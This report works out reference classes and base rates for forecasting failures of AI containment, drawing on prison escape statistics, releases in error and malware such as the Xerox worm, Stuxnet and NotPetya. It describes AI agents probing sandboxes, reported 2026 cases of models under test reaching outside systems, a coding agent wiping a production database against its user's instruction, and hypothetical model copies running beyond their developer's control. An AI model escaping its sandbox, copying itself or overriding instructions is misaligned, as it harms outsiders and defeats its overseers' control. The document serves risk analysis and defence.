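# Choosing reference classes for forecasting failures of AI containment

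## What counts as a containment failure, and what a reference class can tell us

AI containment is the set of technical and organisational limits on what an AI system can reach or affect outside its assigned environment. Developers rely on these limits because they now run models as agents, which write and execute code, open files and use other software for hours or days with little supervision. The basic tool is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment where an agent can work or be tested on its hacking skills without affecting real systems. Network limits determine whether the agent can reach the internet or the developer's other machines. Developers also restrict access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone with a copy can run the model on powerful enough hardware.

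Most containment is ordinary computer security. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI tightened its containment with stronger sandboxes for model-written code, a firmer separation between risky workloads and the internet, and fewer standing privileges (access rights that stay on even when nobody needs them). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an AI system's affordances, the resources and openings its environment offers, from its permissions, the authorisations to use them. For example, cutting the network cable removes an affordance, while requiring the agent to ask before it sends an email withholds a permission.

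A containment failure is an event in which an AI system has an effect outside those limits, whether or not it meant to and even if the boundary did not break. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* separates sandbox escapes, in which a model exploits a flaw in the barrier, from misconfigurations, in which human error has left the boundary open. Both are containment failures, but they probably occur at different rates. Escapes are likely to increase as models become more skilled, and misconfigurations as people set up more test environments in a hurry. Disobeying an instruction is not enough to count as a containment failure. Stix and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. If the database was inside the environment assigned to the agent, this was a failure of control but not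 of containment.

A developer that knew how often its containment boundaries fail could decide how many layers to use and which tests are too risky to run. The failure rate became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that models under test had got out of their environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models got into the real systems of three organisations.

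### Four levels of severity

Events of very different weight go by the name of containment failure. Four levels keep them apart, each with a hypothetical event:

1. An attempt. During a coding test an agent probes its sandbox for a route to the internet. A monitor blocks the action and nothing outside changes.
2. A crossing. The agent gets through and reads a page on a public website. Nobody is worse off.
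3. Harm to outsiders. The agent enters another company's server and knocks a service offline for a morning before the developer ends the run.
4. Lasting operation beyond the developer's control. A copy of the model runs for weeks on computers that the developer cannot find or cannot shut down.

An attempt is strictly a near miss, since the barrier held, but it belongs on the scale because it shows how heavily a barrier is tested. Anthropic has built a classifier (an automatic detector) that blocks an aggressive probe before it executes, ends the task and alerts a person. Every event it catches in time counts as an attempt.

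A case need not climb the levels one by one. An agent can wander through an open boundary without any attempt at escape, so the chance of a crossing in a given run has two parts:

c = a × s + m

where a is the chance of an attempt, s is the share of attempts that succeed, and m is the chance of a crossing through a boundary that someone left open. A forecaster who watches only attempts misses m entirely, and m may well be the larger term.

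One of two published scales for related events comes from Stix and colleagues at the evaluation group Apollo Research. They read 130 works, found 40 scenarios of AI loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate their economic damage. They plotted these by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), and derived three degrees of loss of control. Deviation is limited harm that people can stop with few resources. Bounded Loss of Control is great damage that people can still contain, though doing so may take vast resources. Strict Loss of Control is permanent and maximal harm, such as human extinction. The border between Deviation and Bounded Loss of Control is about $1.4 billion of economic damage, which is the US government's 2011 threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation.

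Stix and colleagues don't count anything below that border as loss of control. None of the 12 scenarios fell below it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which a small incident could hardly be. The border is sensible for national preparedness, but using it for forecasting would exclude most of the data, because attempts, crossings and all but the most expensive harms to outsiders would count as Deviation. The scale also doesn't capture lasting operation well, because Stix and colleagues used a single estimate of economic damage for both axes. A highly persistent but so far harmless copy of a model, running unnoticed on rented machines, would rank at the bottom.

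The other scale, set out in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, grades the state of the whole field. Level 0 means no worrying signs anywhere, and Level 1 means signs seen only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use or several research findings of the same behaviour, and Level 3 covers consistent patterns across deployments. Level 4 means widespread incidents with concealment and measurable harm, and Level 5 means the fundamental failure of control mechanisms. If ten developers each had one harmless crossing in the same month, the level might rise even though no single event was worse than a crossing. The scale is therefore useful as an alarm but awkward for counting events. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), also from the institute, placed that summer's incidents at Level 2 because the behaviour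 had moved from tests to real systems and the cases pointed to the same indicator.

### Base rates and exposure

A forecaster can give a probability for "Will containment fail?" only after specifying the severity level, the population of systems and the period.

An invented example shows how much a forecast depends on these terms. A developer looks back over 200,000 runs, each one execution of an AI agent on one task from start to stop, and finds two crossings. The past runs are the reference class, a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to a new case to predict it. They are also the exposure, the amount of opportunity for failure. Dividing the number of crossings by the exposure gives the base rate, one crossing per 100,000 runs. Suppose the developer makes 50,000 runs a year, nine other developers each make the same number with the same base rate, one crossing in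 a thousand leads to lasting operation beyond the developer's control, and runs fail independently of each other. The chance of at least one such loss of control is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the expected number of these events.

| Event | Systems | Period | Expected number | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | One developer | One month | 0.04 | 4% |
| Crossing | One developer | One year | 0.5 | 39% |
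| Crossing | Ten developers | One year | 5 | 99% |
| Lasting operation | Ten developers | One year | 0.005 | 0.5% |

All four rows describe the same world, so two people who put the risk of "containment failure" at 99% and at 0.5% may differ only in how they define the term.

Official definitions also differ on which incidents count. The EU code, as Stix and colleagues quote it, refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which, read literally, covers the wiped database. That incident falls far short of the definition in the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large international panel of experts, which requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control".

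A count of failures is nearly worthless for prediction without the number of runs it came from. If the developer had found its two crossings in 2,000 runs instead of 200,000, the rate would be a hundred times higher, but the headline would be the same. Anthropic's review is more useful than most incident news because it included both numbers. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that the review found six affected runs among 141,006. Even with both numbers, a small count leaves the rate uncertain. Two events in 200,000 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 3.6 events per 100,000 runs.

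The unit of exposure is another problem. A five-minute run offers less opportunity for failure than a four-day run, but each counts as one run. Exposure is measured in prisoner-years for prisons and laboratory-years for laboratories, and there is no agreed way to convert either into runs.

### The outside view

AI systems have a short record, so a forecaster who wants more data must take it from other kinds of confinement. The argument for doing so comes from psychology. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US defence research agency, Kahneman and Tversky distinguished singular information, about the case at hand, from distributional information, about how similar cases turned out. For a forecast of a new novel's sales, the plot and the author are singular information, and the sales figures of other novels are distributional. People lean on singular information even when it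 is scanty and unreliable. Later writers call a prediction from the details of the case the inside view, and one from the record of similar cases the outside view.

The inside view errs towards optimism partly because small risks add up. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs may be substantial. Similarly, if an engineer lists twenty independent ways out of a sandbox, each with a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of them works is about 18%, and that excludes any routes missing from the list.

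The remedy that Kahneman and Tversky proposed does not discard the inside view. The forecast should fall between the average of the class and the value that the details suggest, and it should lie closer to the average the less predictable such outcomes are. A simple way to write this is

forecast = m + r × (s − m)

with m for the class average, s for the inside estimate and r for predictability, from 0 (details are worthless) to 1 (details settle the matter). If the record shows one crossing per 100,000 runs, the engineers expect 0.1, and details have predicted little in the past, say r = 0.2, the forecast is 0.82. They offered the procedure as a suggestion for better practice that nobody had yet evaluated systematically.

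Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the idea into a working method for large construction projects. The forecaster first picks a class of past projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough for the projects to be comparable. The forecaster then establishes how outcomes were distributed in that class, and finally finds the new project's place in the distribution.

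Flyvbjerg illustrates this with an experience of Kahneman's. A team in Israel was writing a school curriculum, and its members guessed they needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert how long comparable teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The expert had known this but had not thought to use it. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

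Flyvbjerg attributes errors in project forecasts to both optimism and strategic misrepresentation, in which planners shade their numbers to win approval. Both could distort a developer's estimate of its own containment, but not the record of other people's barriers, or at least not in the same direction. Flyvbjerg also concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent, and that the right class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies. Both limits apply to AI containment. Kahneman and Tversky went further and called some prediction problems "essentially unique", with hardly any distributional information available, and some people think AI is one of them.

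Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by comparing a different quantity. Kahneman and Tversky point out that the costs of development projects in different industries can't be compared, but the percentages by which the projects exceeded their budgets compare quite well. For containment, the equivalent quantities are the share of all crossings that harmed outsiders and the share of everything that got out that was back under control within a month. These shares don't require converting between prisoner-years and runs, so they may transfer between reference classes better than rates do.

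### The reference class problem

Reference class forecasting is harder to apply when a project fits more than one class. In Flyvbjerg's figures, costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail projects and 33.8% for bridges and tunnels. An underground railway fits both classes, so it is unclear which figure its planners should use.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) define it as the situation where a case belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome is more frequent in one than in the other. In their example, 99% of the people at a rodeo entered without paying, but only 10% of the boy scouts and 33% of the Canadians there did. Alfred is a Canadian and a former boy scout, and there are no statistics on Canadian boy scouts. The data therefore support three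 different probabilities that Alfred sneaked in and give no basis for choosing among them.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That rule doesn't settle Alfred's case, because neither scouts nor Canadians is the narrower class, and many philosophers have concluded that we can infer nothing in such cases. But Thorn argues in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* that we can often still draw a reasonable and informative conclusion. If Thorn is right, forecasters who find conflicting rates have a reason to combine the classes rather than give up.

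In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that the problem arises in some form for every account of probability that gives real guidance on what to believe, not only for those that equate probability with frequency. Hájek responds by treating all probability as conditional. On this view, there is no such thing as the probability that Alfred paid, only the probability that he paid given that he is a scout, or given that he is Canadian. This removes the puzzle about which number is the true one but, as Hájek admits, does not tell anyone which condition to act on.

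An AI agent in a sandbox resembles a prisoner under guard, a program that can spread, a hazard inside a laboratory and an employee with access to secrets. Nobody has statistics on things that are all four. This case is harder than Alfred's in one respect, because Alfred actually was a scout and a Canadian. An AI agent only resembles a prisoner, so the forecaster must judge how close the resemblance is before applying any rate.

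Roth and Tolbert show that the reference class problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions. If two forecasting models disagree about a large group of cases, the outcomes in that group will prove at least one of them wrong. Developers make hundreds of thousands of runs, so rival forecasts of attempts, and perhaps of crossings, can be tested this way. But the first case of lasting operation beyond a developer's control is a single event, and Roth and Tolbert do not solve the problem for single events.

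### Six questions of fit

No rule selects the reference class, so the forecaster has to ask how well each candidate fits, meaning how far it shares the features that drive failure in the AI case. The forecaster can test fit with six questions.

1. Does the confined thing seek a way out? If it does, it will tend to find the weakest point of the barrier, and a more capable inmate will find it sooner. If it does not, failures come from accident and carelessness, and their rate depends mainly on the people in charge. AI needs both kinds of evidence, one for the escapes and one for the misconfigurations.

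2. Can it copy itself? Where it cannot, harm grows roughly in step with the number of crossings. Where it can, one crossing may account for nearly all the harm in the record, and an average over past cases says little about the next.

3. How strong and how varied are the barriers? Three independent barriers that each fail once in a hundred trials fail together once in a million. Three that depend on the same login server may fail together once in a hundred. OpenAI's changes of 2026 aimed at this weakness: according to Campus Technology, the company removed potentially vulnerable shared services and set out to keep one compromised workload from opening up the wider network.

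4. Are failures detected and reported? The recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of failures that someone notices and by the share of those that someone makes public. If people notice half and publish a fifth of what they notice, the record shows a tenth of the failures. The detection lag, the time between a failure and its discovery by those responsible, matters as well, since recent failures are still missing from any count. For AI the gap may be widening. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do.

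5. Can people recapture what gets out? Recapture, meaning bringing what got out back under control, is what separates a crossing or a passing harm from lasting operation. A class in which it is routine can inform a forecast of crossings and still mislead badly about the severest level. Ending a run is easy while the run is on the developer's machines; nobody can recall a copied file of weights with any confidence that no further copy exists.

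6. Is the rate stable over time? A base rate predicts only if the process behind it carries on much as before. Flyvbjerg's method worked for railways partly because nothing had changed: forecasts of construction costs were as inaccurate at the end of a 70-year record as at the beginning. Developers replace their models several times a year and rebuild their barriers after each embarrassment, so last year's rate describes other systems behind other walls.

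## Prison escapes

Prisons confine people who want to leave, and governments have counted escapes for decades. The counts vary widely with the kind of prison and with what the authorities count as an escape. To make them comparable, this section gives rates per 10,000 prisoner-years. For example, a prison system that holds 10,000 people for a year and has two escapes has a rate of 2.

### England and Wales

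Officials in England and Wales classify unlawful departures by the barrier that the prisoner had to overcome. The Ministry of Justice's *Guide to HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026) defines four kinds (HMPPS is the prison and probation service):

- An escape is a breach of the secure perimeter of a closed prison, or a getaway from the staff escorting a prisoner to court or hospital. It counts only if the prisoner stays free for 15 minutes or commits an offence before recapture. Tricking staff into an early release, for instance by impersonating another prisoner, also counts.
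- An abscond is a departure that involves no physical barrier and no direct supervision, which is possible only in open conditions.
- A failure to return occurs when a prisoner on temporary licence is not back by midnight on the due date.
- A release in error occurs when staff let out someone who should have stayed, and nobody brought the mistake about on purpose.

The Ministry of Justice's *HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026) has the counts for the year to March 2026. Its incident rates imply an average population of about 87,300.

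| Departure | Number | Per 10,000 prisoner-years | Still at large after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from inside a prison | 0 | 0 | – |
| Escape from an escort | 14 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Abscond | 78 | 8.9 | 30 |
| Failure to return | 51 | 5.8 | 12 |
| Release in error | 192 | 22 | not given |

No one escaped from inside a prison that year, and there have been at most four such escapes in any year since 2005. The true rate could still be above zero, because a rate of 0.34 would produce a year with no escapes about one time in twenty. Among Category A prisoners, whose escape would be most dangerous, there have been two escapes in 29 years.

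All 14 escapes happened in transit, where there are fewer barriers. Contractors made 589,420 escort journeys and lost 11 prisoners, or about one per 54,000 journeys. The journey may be a more useful unit for AI than the prisoner-year because, like an AI run, it has a start, an end and someone responsible for it throughout.

The abscond rate of 8.9 per 10,000 prisoner-years is misleadingly low because most prisoners are in closed prisons, where absconding is impossible. Among people serving sentences for theft in open prisons, the ministry reports 112 absconds per 1,000 prisoners, or 1,120 per 10,000 prisoner-years. Absconds fell from 1,301 in the year to March 2004 to 57 in the year to March 2025, but have recently risen to 78.

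### The United States

American figures are older and cruder. According to KXXV's *How common are prison escapes in the US*, the US has no central federal database of escapes, and the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the government's main source of prison data, does not separate breakouts from absences without leave. Absences without leave include walking off a worksite or not reporting back to a halfway house. The bureau's *Prisoners in 2023* (2025) excludes both breakouts and absences without leave from its counts of admissions and releases.

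The best national counts with a denominator therefore come from the 1990s. Slate's *How Often Do Prisoners Escape* (2001) gives the bureau's figures for state prisons: 14,305 escapes and absences among 780,357 prisoners in 1993, and 6,530 among 1,100,224 in 1998. Culp's *Frequency and Characteristics of Prison Escapes in the United States* (2005) used several national surveys from 1988 to 1998 to estimate that about 1.4% of prisoners escaped each year, that 3% escaped at some point in their term, and that 88.5% of escapes were from minimum-security facilities. If that last share is right, escapes from other facilities came to about 16 per 10,000 prisoner-years.

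Counts from the same decade can differ by more than a factor of two. Prison Legal News' *Prison Escapes and Killings Down* reports a survey of prison systems that found 5,793 escapes in 1991, well under half the bureau's figure for 1993. Escape rates were falling at the time, so the difference probably comes from what each count included.

State records show the effect of security level more clearly. An excerpt of the California Department of Corrections' *CA DOC Annual Escape Report 2005* gives the number of escapes and the average number of prisoners at each kind of site. Prison Legal News' *Prison Population Up, Escapes Down* breaks down Washington state's escapes by security level but gives only the total prison population, so the table's rate for medium and maximum security is lower than the true rate.

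| Population and definition | Escapes | Prisoners | Per 10,000 prisoner-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington 1989, all escapes | 148 | 7,905 | 187 |
| State prisons 1993, escapes and absences | 14,305 | 780,357 | 183 |
| State prisons 1988–98, Culp's estimate | – | – | about 140 |
| State prisons 1998, escapes and absences | 6,530 | 1,100,224 | 59 |
| California 2005, camps | 15 | 4,229 | 35 |
| Washington 1989, medium and maximum security only | 3 | 7,905 | 4 |
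| California 2005, institutions | 6 | 153,839 | 0.4 |
| Federal prisons 1999 | 1 | over 115,000 | under 0.1 |

The highest escape rate is about two thousand times the lowest. Within California, a prisoner in a camp was about 90 times as likely to escape as one in an institution. That ratio probably understates how much the barrier matters, because prisons tend to reserve the places that are easiest to leave for the people they consider least likely to run.

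Escape counts depend as much on whether they include walk-aways as on how secure the prisons are. *Annual Escape Report Calendar Year 1994* (Coursey, 1995) reported 56 escapes from California's institutions and camps and 985 from its community correctional centres. Including the centres multiplies the state's total by almost 19. More recently, CBS News' *Prison escapes in America* found over 1,100 escapes in 26 states over five years. Montana had 381, the most of any state, and all but three were from unsecured facilities. Its count is high largely because it sends many people to halfway houses to find work.

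Forecasters thus can't apply a single prison escape rate to AI. An agent in a sealed sandbox with no network connection resembles a prisoner in a closed prison. An agent with internet access and an instruction not to misuse it is closer to a prisoner in an open one, because the developer has forbidden misuse but not blocked it. An average over both settings will be too high for the first agent and far too low for the second.

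### How people escape and what happens next

*Escapes From Correctional Custody* (Peterson, Fera and Mellow, 2016) covers 611 people in 503 escapes from 398 American prisons and jails (jails are local facilities, mostly for people awaiting trial or serving short sentences). A summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, *Jeff Mellow*, describes many of the escapes as opportunistic and any plans as often simple. Some people escaped soon after bad news, such as a parole denial, a new charge or a transfer to a stricter prison. The study has no denominator, so it cannot give an escape rate, but it suggests that the chance of an attempt depends on the prisoner's situation as well as on the barrier.

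Most escapes involve no violence. Peterson and Mellow (2024), in *How often and under what circumstances do escapes from prison and jail*, found violence in 19.2% of the incidents in a sample of 610 escapees. It occurred during the breakout in 10.9% of incidents, in the community in 8.4% and during recapture in 5.7%, with some overlap. The community figure is the nearest equivalent to harm to outsiders on the four-level scale. It may be too high for escapes in general, because Peterson and Mellow relied on public sources, which probably miss many uneventful walk-aways. They say their sample is not representative. But the figure leaves out theft and other non-violent harm.

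Deaths are much rarer, but a single escape can cause several. According to the survey behind Prison Legal News's figures, escapees killed five private citizens in two years, over more than 15,000 escapes. CBS News describes an escape from a prison bus in Texas after which a convicted murderer killed a family of five, as many people as the survey counted across all those escapes. Average harm per escape is therefore unreliable even for prisons, and it may be less reliable for AI systems, which could copy themselves.

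Police recapture most escapees. *Catch 'em if you can* (Peterson, 2024) found that more than 91% were back in custody within a year and that very few stayed free for more than a few days. People who had walked away from unsecured facilities were less likely to be caught and took longer to catch. Recapture was slower in England, where 6 of 35 escapees over the three years to March 2026 were still at large after 30 days, as were 45 of 135 absconders over the last two of those years. In both countries, people who left without having to break out were harder to recapture, perhaps because police put less effort into finding them.

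### Releases in error

In the year to March 2026, English and Welsh prisons released almost 14 people by mistake for each one who escaped. The year before, the ratio was 26 to one. Escapes make up 4% of the 335 departures in the first table, and releases in error make up 57%. A forecaster who studied locks, walls and guards and predicted the number of escapes exactly would have missed nearly all of these departures.

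In October 2025, a prison freed a sex offender who was due for deportation, which led the government to commission a review of these mistakes. Owens (2026), in *Independent Review into Releases in Error*, identified four types of error: miscalculating a sentence, missing a document, recording the wrong court outcome and confusing one prisoner with another. In one case a prison released a father instead of his son, who had the same name and case number. The court's paperwork gave the son's date of birth, but nobody at the prison noticed.

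Recorded releases in error had been rising since 2022 and jumped in 2024. The prison service attributes the jump to specific, temporary pressures and says the underlying rate had not changed permanently. Prisons were nearly full, so the government let many prisoners out earlier. The new rules excluded people jailed for breaching a restraining order, but some of those people were in prison under an outdated law that the exclusion didn't cover, and prisons released 38 of them by mistake. Owens points out that the service's explanation is an operational judgement and that nobody had done a full causal analysis.

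The 38 cases are only about an eighth of the 312 releases in error that the ministry now records for that year, so they account for at most part of the jump. Owens puts more weight on the general state of the system. Prison offices had to implement 20 changes to policy or law between March 2023 and November 2025, often calculated release dates by hand, and copied information between computer systems that could not exchange data. One prison's inbox for court documents received over 60 emails in two hours.

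Recorded errors have since fallen from an average of 18 a month between April and October to 8.5 a month between December and March, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Releases in Error from 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026*. The fall is consistent with the official view that the pressures were temporary, but it could also reflect temporary extra care after the October scandal. Part of it may disappear as more errors are discovered.

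Many releases in error are detected late, so the counts rise after they are first published. In November 2025, the Ministry of Justice's *Releases in Error from 1 April 2025 to 31 October 2025* (2025) counted 91. The later publication counts 129 for the same seven months, 42% more. The previous year's total grew from 258 to 312 after the usual cut-off date. If the latest annual total of 192 grows in the same proportion, it will reach about 232.

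Some errors are never discovered. Owens explains that prisons often learn of a mistake only when the released person comes back into contact with the justice system. One man was free for 255 days after a court clerk recorded his prison sentence as non-custodial, and the mistake was discovered only because he was accused of another offence. The official statistics also leave out cases in which the prison correctly followed a mistaken court order.

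At Owens's request, officials checked 386 randomly chosen releases that nobody had flagged as errors. They found two more mistakes, or 0.5%, compared with a known error rate of about 0.17% of releases. Taken at face value, this would mean three undetected errors for every detected one. With only two cases, however, the true share of undetected errors could be anywhere from about 0.06% to 1.9%. The ministry concluded that there was no large-scale problem. Owens replied that the sample could not support this conclusion, partly because it did not specifically account for complicated sentences, where errors are more likely.

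In the two newly found errors, one prisoner left two days early and the other left five days early. The same check found that prisons had held 14 people too long, by up to 12 days. One would expect an overloaded clerical process to make mistakes in both directions, and these mistakes have little to do with how badly anyone wants to get out. Some early releases are more serious, and in one case that Owens examined, a robber stayed free for 174 days and committed a firearms offence.

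### How well prisons fit AI

Prison escapes resemble AI containment failures most closely in motive and barriers. Some prisoners look for a way out, learn the guards' habits and wait for a weak moment, and no other class considered here includes so much deliberate effort against a physical barrier. Prisons also have layered barriers, including cells, perimeters, staff and searches. The motives match only partly, because a prisoner usually wants freedom for its own sake, while an AI agent may cross a boundary just because its task is easier on the other side.

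The layers can also fail together. The 38 mistaken releases in 2024 had one cause, a gap in a rule that many prisons applied. AI developers run the same risk when they copy one faulty configuration into hundreds of test environments. Such clusters undermine the assumption that failures are independent. The developer in the earlier example had 0.5 expected crossings a year and a 39% chance of at least one. If crossings occurred at the same average rate but always in groups of five from a common cause, that chance would drop to about 10%, but any year with a crossing would have at least five.

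Prison escapes are a poor match for AI containment failures when it comes to copying and recapture. An escaped prisoner is one person, with a face, a family and fingerprints on file. Bryce Peterson told CBS News that escapees tend to be preoccupied with staying free and finding food, water and shelter. A copy of a model needs a computer and electricity, and the search must continue after one copy is found because there may be others.

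Prison escapes are also easier to detect. A prisoner who climbs a wall leaves an empty cell, which staff will notice at the next count. An AI agent that reaches an outside server is still running on the developer's machines, so nothing is visibly missing. In that respect, an AI crossing is more like a release in error, which looks like an ordinary release until someone checks the paperwork. The 15-minute rule for escapes would be a bad rule for AI, since an agent can do a great deal of damage in 15 minutes.

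Prisons differ from AI containment most in their stability. Prison authorities have had centuries to learn, and prisoners do not become stronger or cleverer from one year to the next. New York recorded 71 escapes from 1992 to 1996 (Lyons, 1997, *Inmate Escape Incidents 1992-1996*) and nine from 2005 to 2009 (Lyons, 2010, *Inmate Escape Incidents 2005-2009*). AI developers have only begun to learn, and each new model is more capable than the last. Today's prison escape rates therefore probably understate the rate of escapes from an AI sandbox of comparable strictness.

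These differences rule out using a prison rate directly as the chance of an AI crossing. The class is more useful for estimating the split between the two terms in c = a × s + m, where a × s is successful attempts and m is crossings through a boundary that someone left open. Escapes belong to the first term, and releases in error are the closest match to the second. Absconds and failures to return also belong to the first term, but nothing blocks these attempts, so s is close to 1. Releases in error made up 57% of the English total in the latest year if the forecaster includes absconds and failures to return, and 93% if not. The year before, the shares were 73% and 96%.

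A sensible starting assumption is therefore that most AI crossings happen at boundaries left open by mistake. The comparison is inexact because a prisoner released by mistake nearly always leaves, whereas an agent may never find the open boundary. The share of crossings at open boundaries should also fall as models get better at breaking through closed ones.

Prison data can also help a forecaster correct an incident count. The English revisions suggest adding about 20% to a count made soon after the end of the year and about 40% to one made within weeks. These corrections don't account for failures that nobody ever finds. The correction may be smaller for AI developers with good automatic logs and larger for those that rarely read their logs.

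Prison escapes are of little use for forecasting whether a model will keep operating beyond its developer's control. Almost 9% of the American escapees were still free after a year, even though the police knew exactly who they were looking for. If a copy of a model is harder to find than a person, that figure could serve as a rough lower limit for the share of escaped copies that stay out. Prison data can't be used to estimate how often a crossing produces a copy, because prisoners can't copy themselves.

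## Malware that spread beyond its intended targets

Malware is software that runs on computers against their owners' wishes. Unlike prisoners, malware and AI are both software, and some malware can copy itself. A program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network is called a worm.

Most worms are weak evidence about containment, because their makers wanted them to spread as far as possible. For example, the Shai-Hulud worm infected hundreds of packages in npm, a public registry of software components, in September 2025. It spread from one developer's packages to another's, and nothing suggests that whoever released it wanted it to stop anywhere. A worm belongs in the reference class only if its makers meant it to stay within some limit, such as a handful of computers or a single country, and very few worms meet that condition.

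### The worm at Xerox

*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes an experiment at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where more than 100 networked computers mostly stood idle at night. Shoch and Hupp wanted to use the idle machines as one large computer. Their worm consisted of segments, each a copy of the program running on its own machine. The segments regularly sent each other status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others treated it as failed, found another idle machine and copied the program there. A worm of four segments was therefore supposed to stay at four. The worm could enter only machines that reported being idle, and it contained no code for writing to a local disk.

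One night they left a small worm running, and the next morning they found dozens of crashed machines. They suspected that a copy had been corrupted while moving between computers. The corrupted program crashed each machine it started on, so the worm never reached its intended size and kept searching for replacement machines. Some of the computers were behind locked doors, and when someone restarted a machine, the worm soon took it over and crashed it again.

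Shoch and Hupp had worried about something like this and built in an emergency command, which stopped every segment with a single message over the network. About 100 dead machines remained, but Shoch and Hupp knew of no case in which a worm had tried to write to a disk. The incident was a crossing on the four-level scale because it harmed nobody outside Xerox.

The worm spread because of the rule meant to keep its size constant. Shoch and Hupp later found other ways this could happen. If someone disconnected the cable between two segments for a while, each treated the other as lost and started a replacement, so one worm of two segments became two such worms. In response, Shoch and Hupp made segments shut down if they had constant trouble receiving messages from the others, and added a separate program that monitored the network and could shrink or stop any worm that grew too large. After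 that the worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month.

### The Morris worm

Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm onto the internet in November 1988. According to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a review by the US Congress's audit office, the worm infected up to 6,000 computers within hours and disrupted most major US research centres. University experts removed it from most sites within two days. It used up computing and staff time but did no permanent damage, although GAO found that with a few changes it could have caused widespread damage.

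Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without attracting attention, but it copied itself far too often onto machines that already had it. He had tried to limit the load on each machine, not which machines the worm could reach. The worm had no assigned environment to leave, so it falls outside the reference class. Like the coding agent that wiped its user's database, it is a failure of control but not of containment. It does show how little time people may have to respond when a program copies itself.

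### Stuxnet

Stuxnet's makers built it to sabotage a particular industrial control system, probably in Iran. Each copy recorded the machines it had passed through, which let the security company Symantec trace 12,000 infections back to ten, at five organisations that all had a presence in Iran. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines in more than 155 countries, with about 60% in Iran. The true number was higher, because the count included only machines that could connect to the worm's control servers, and Iran had probably begun to block those connections in August.

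Stuxnet spread beyond its target because the target was hard to reach. The target computers were probably not connected to the internet, so the makers gave Stuxnet several ways to spread in the hope that one copy would reach them. It then spread beyond the five organisations through their partners. Symantec called the extra infections collateral damage and thought the attackers may have considered them necessary. If so, the makers had accepted that the program would spread, rather than misjudged it.

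Stuxnet had a limit on where it could go and a stricter one on what it could damage. The Iran Times explains that its makers designed the worm to do no harm until it found its target, and that it used other machines only as carriers. *Collateral Damage from Offensive Cyber Operations* (Larsson, 2025) nevertheless refers to Stuxnet's considerable civilian impact. Both descriptions can be right if most of that impact was the effort of finding and removing the worm. The AI equivalent would be an agent that enters thousands of other people's servers and changes nothing important on them.

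Symantec's earliest sample of Stuxnet, as of 2011, dated from June 2009, and a security firm first reported the worm in June 2010, so it went undetected for at least a year. Some copies were on machines with no connection to the control servers, so the makers had little means of recalling them. Stuxnet therefore came close to the most severe level, lasting operation beyond the developer's control, but it did little harm to most of the machines it infected. Forecasters shouldn't assume that the most persistent failures are also the most destructive.

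### NotPetya

In June 2017 the Russian military released the NotPetya malware. CNN (2018) reports that it initially targeted computers in Ukraine but then affected companies around the world, including the drugmaker Merck and the delivery company FedEx. It spread beyond Ukraine because large companies had connected their offices there to the rest of their networks. Victims noticed at once because their computers stopped working, but Britain and the United States did not publicly blame Russia until February 2018.

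The White House put the damage from NotPetya at billions of dollars. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the shipping company Maersk lost $300 million and that the security firm ESET estimated 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. If both figures are right and Maersk's losses were mostly outside Ukraine, the total was at least about $1.5 billion. But a firm like ESET can count infected machines more easily than lost revenue, so its estimate may reflect where the infections were more than where the money was lost.

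It is uncertain whether NotPetya belongs in the class. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate", which suggests that its makers had set no limit. But the Irregular Warfare Initiative cites reports that NotPetya also did some harm in Russia, though nobody has tried to measure how much. A military presumably does not want to damage its own country, so the program probably exceeded some limit. It is much less clear whether its makers also wanted to spare Maersk.

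### How copying drives severity

When a program that can copy itself gets out, the harm depends on how many copies follow. Suppose each copy makes R further copies on average before someone removes it. If R is below 1, one escaped copy leads to an expected total of

1 / (1 − R)

copies, including itself. An R of 0.5 gives two copies, 0.9 gives ten and 0.99 gives a hundred. At 1 or above, the expected total grows until the program runs out of machines or people find a way to bring R down. A small change in how quickly defenders remove copies can therefore turn a minor incident into a very large one.

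The number of infections that followed each release of Stuxnet varied widely. Its makers planted the March 2010 version once, at one organisation, and that version accounted for about 8,300 of the infections that Symantec analysed, or 69%. The other nine initial infections, five of them with an almost identical version in April, led to an average of about 410 each. Symantec warned that it had recovered only a small share of all samples, which may have skewed the figures. It also suggested that the March copy may have landed in a department with weaker security, in which case the difference came from where the worm started rather than from its design.

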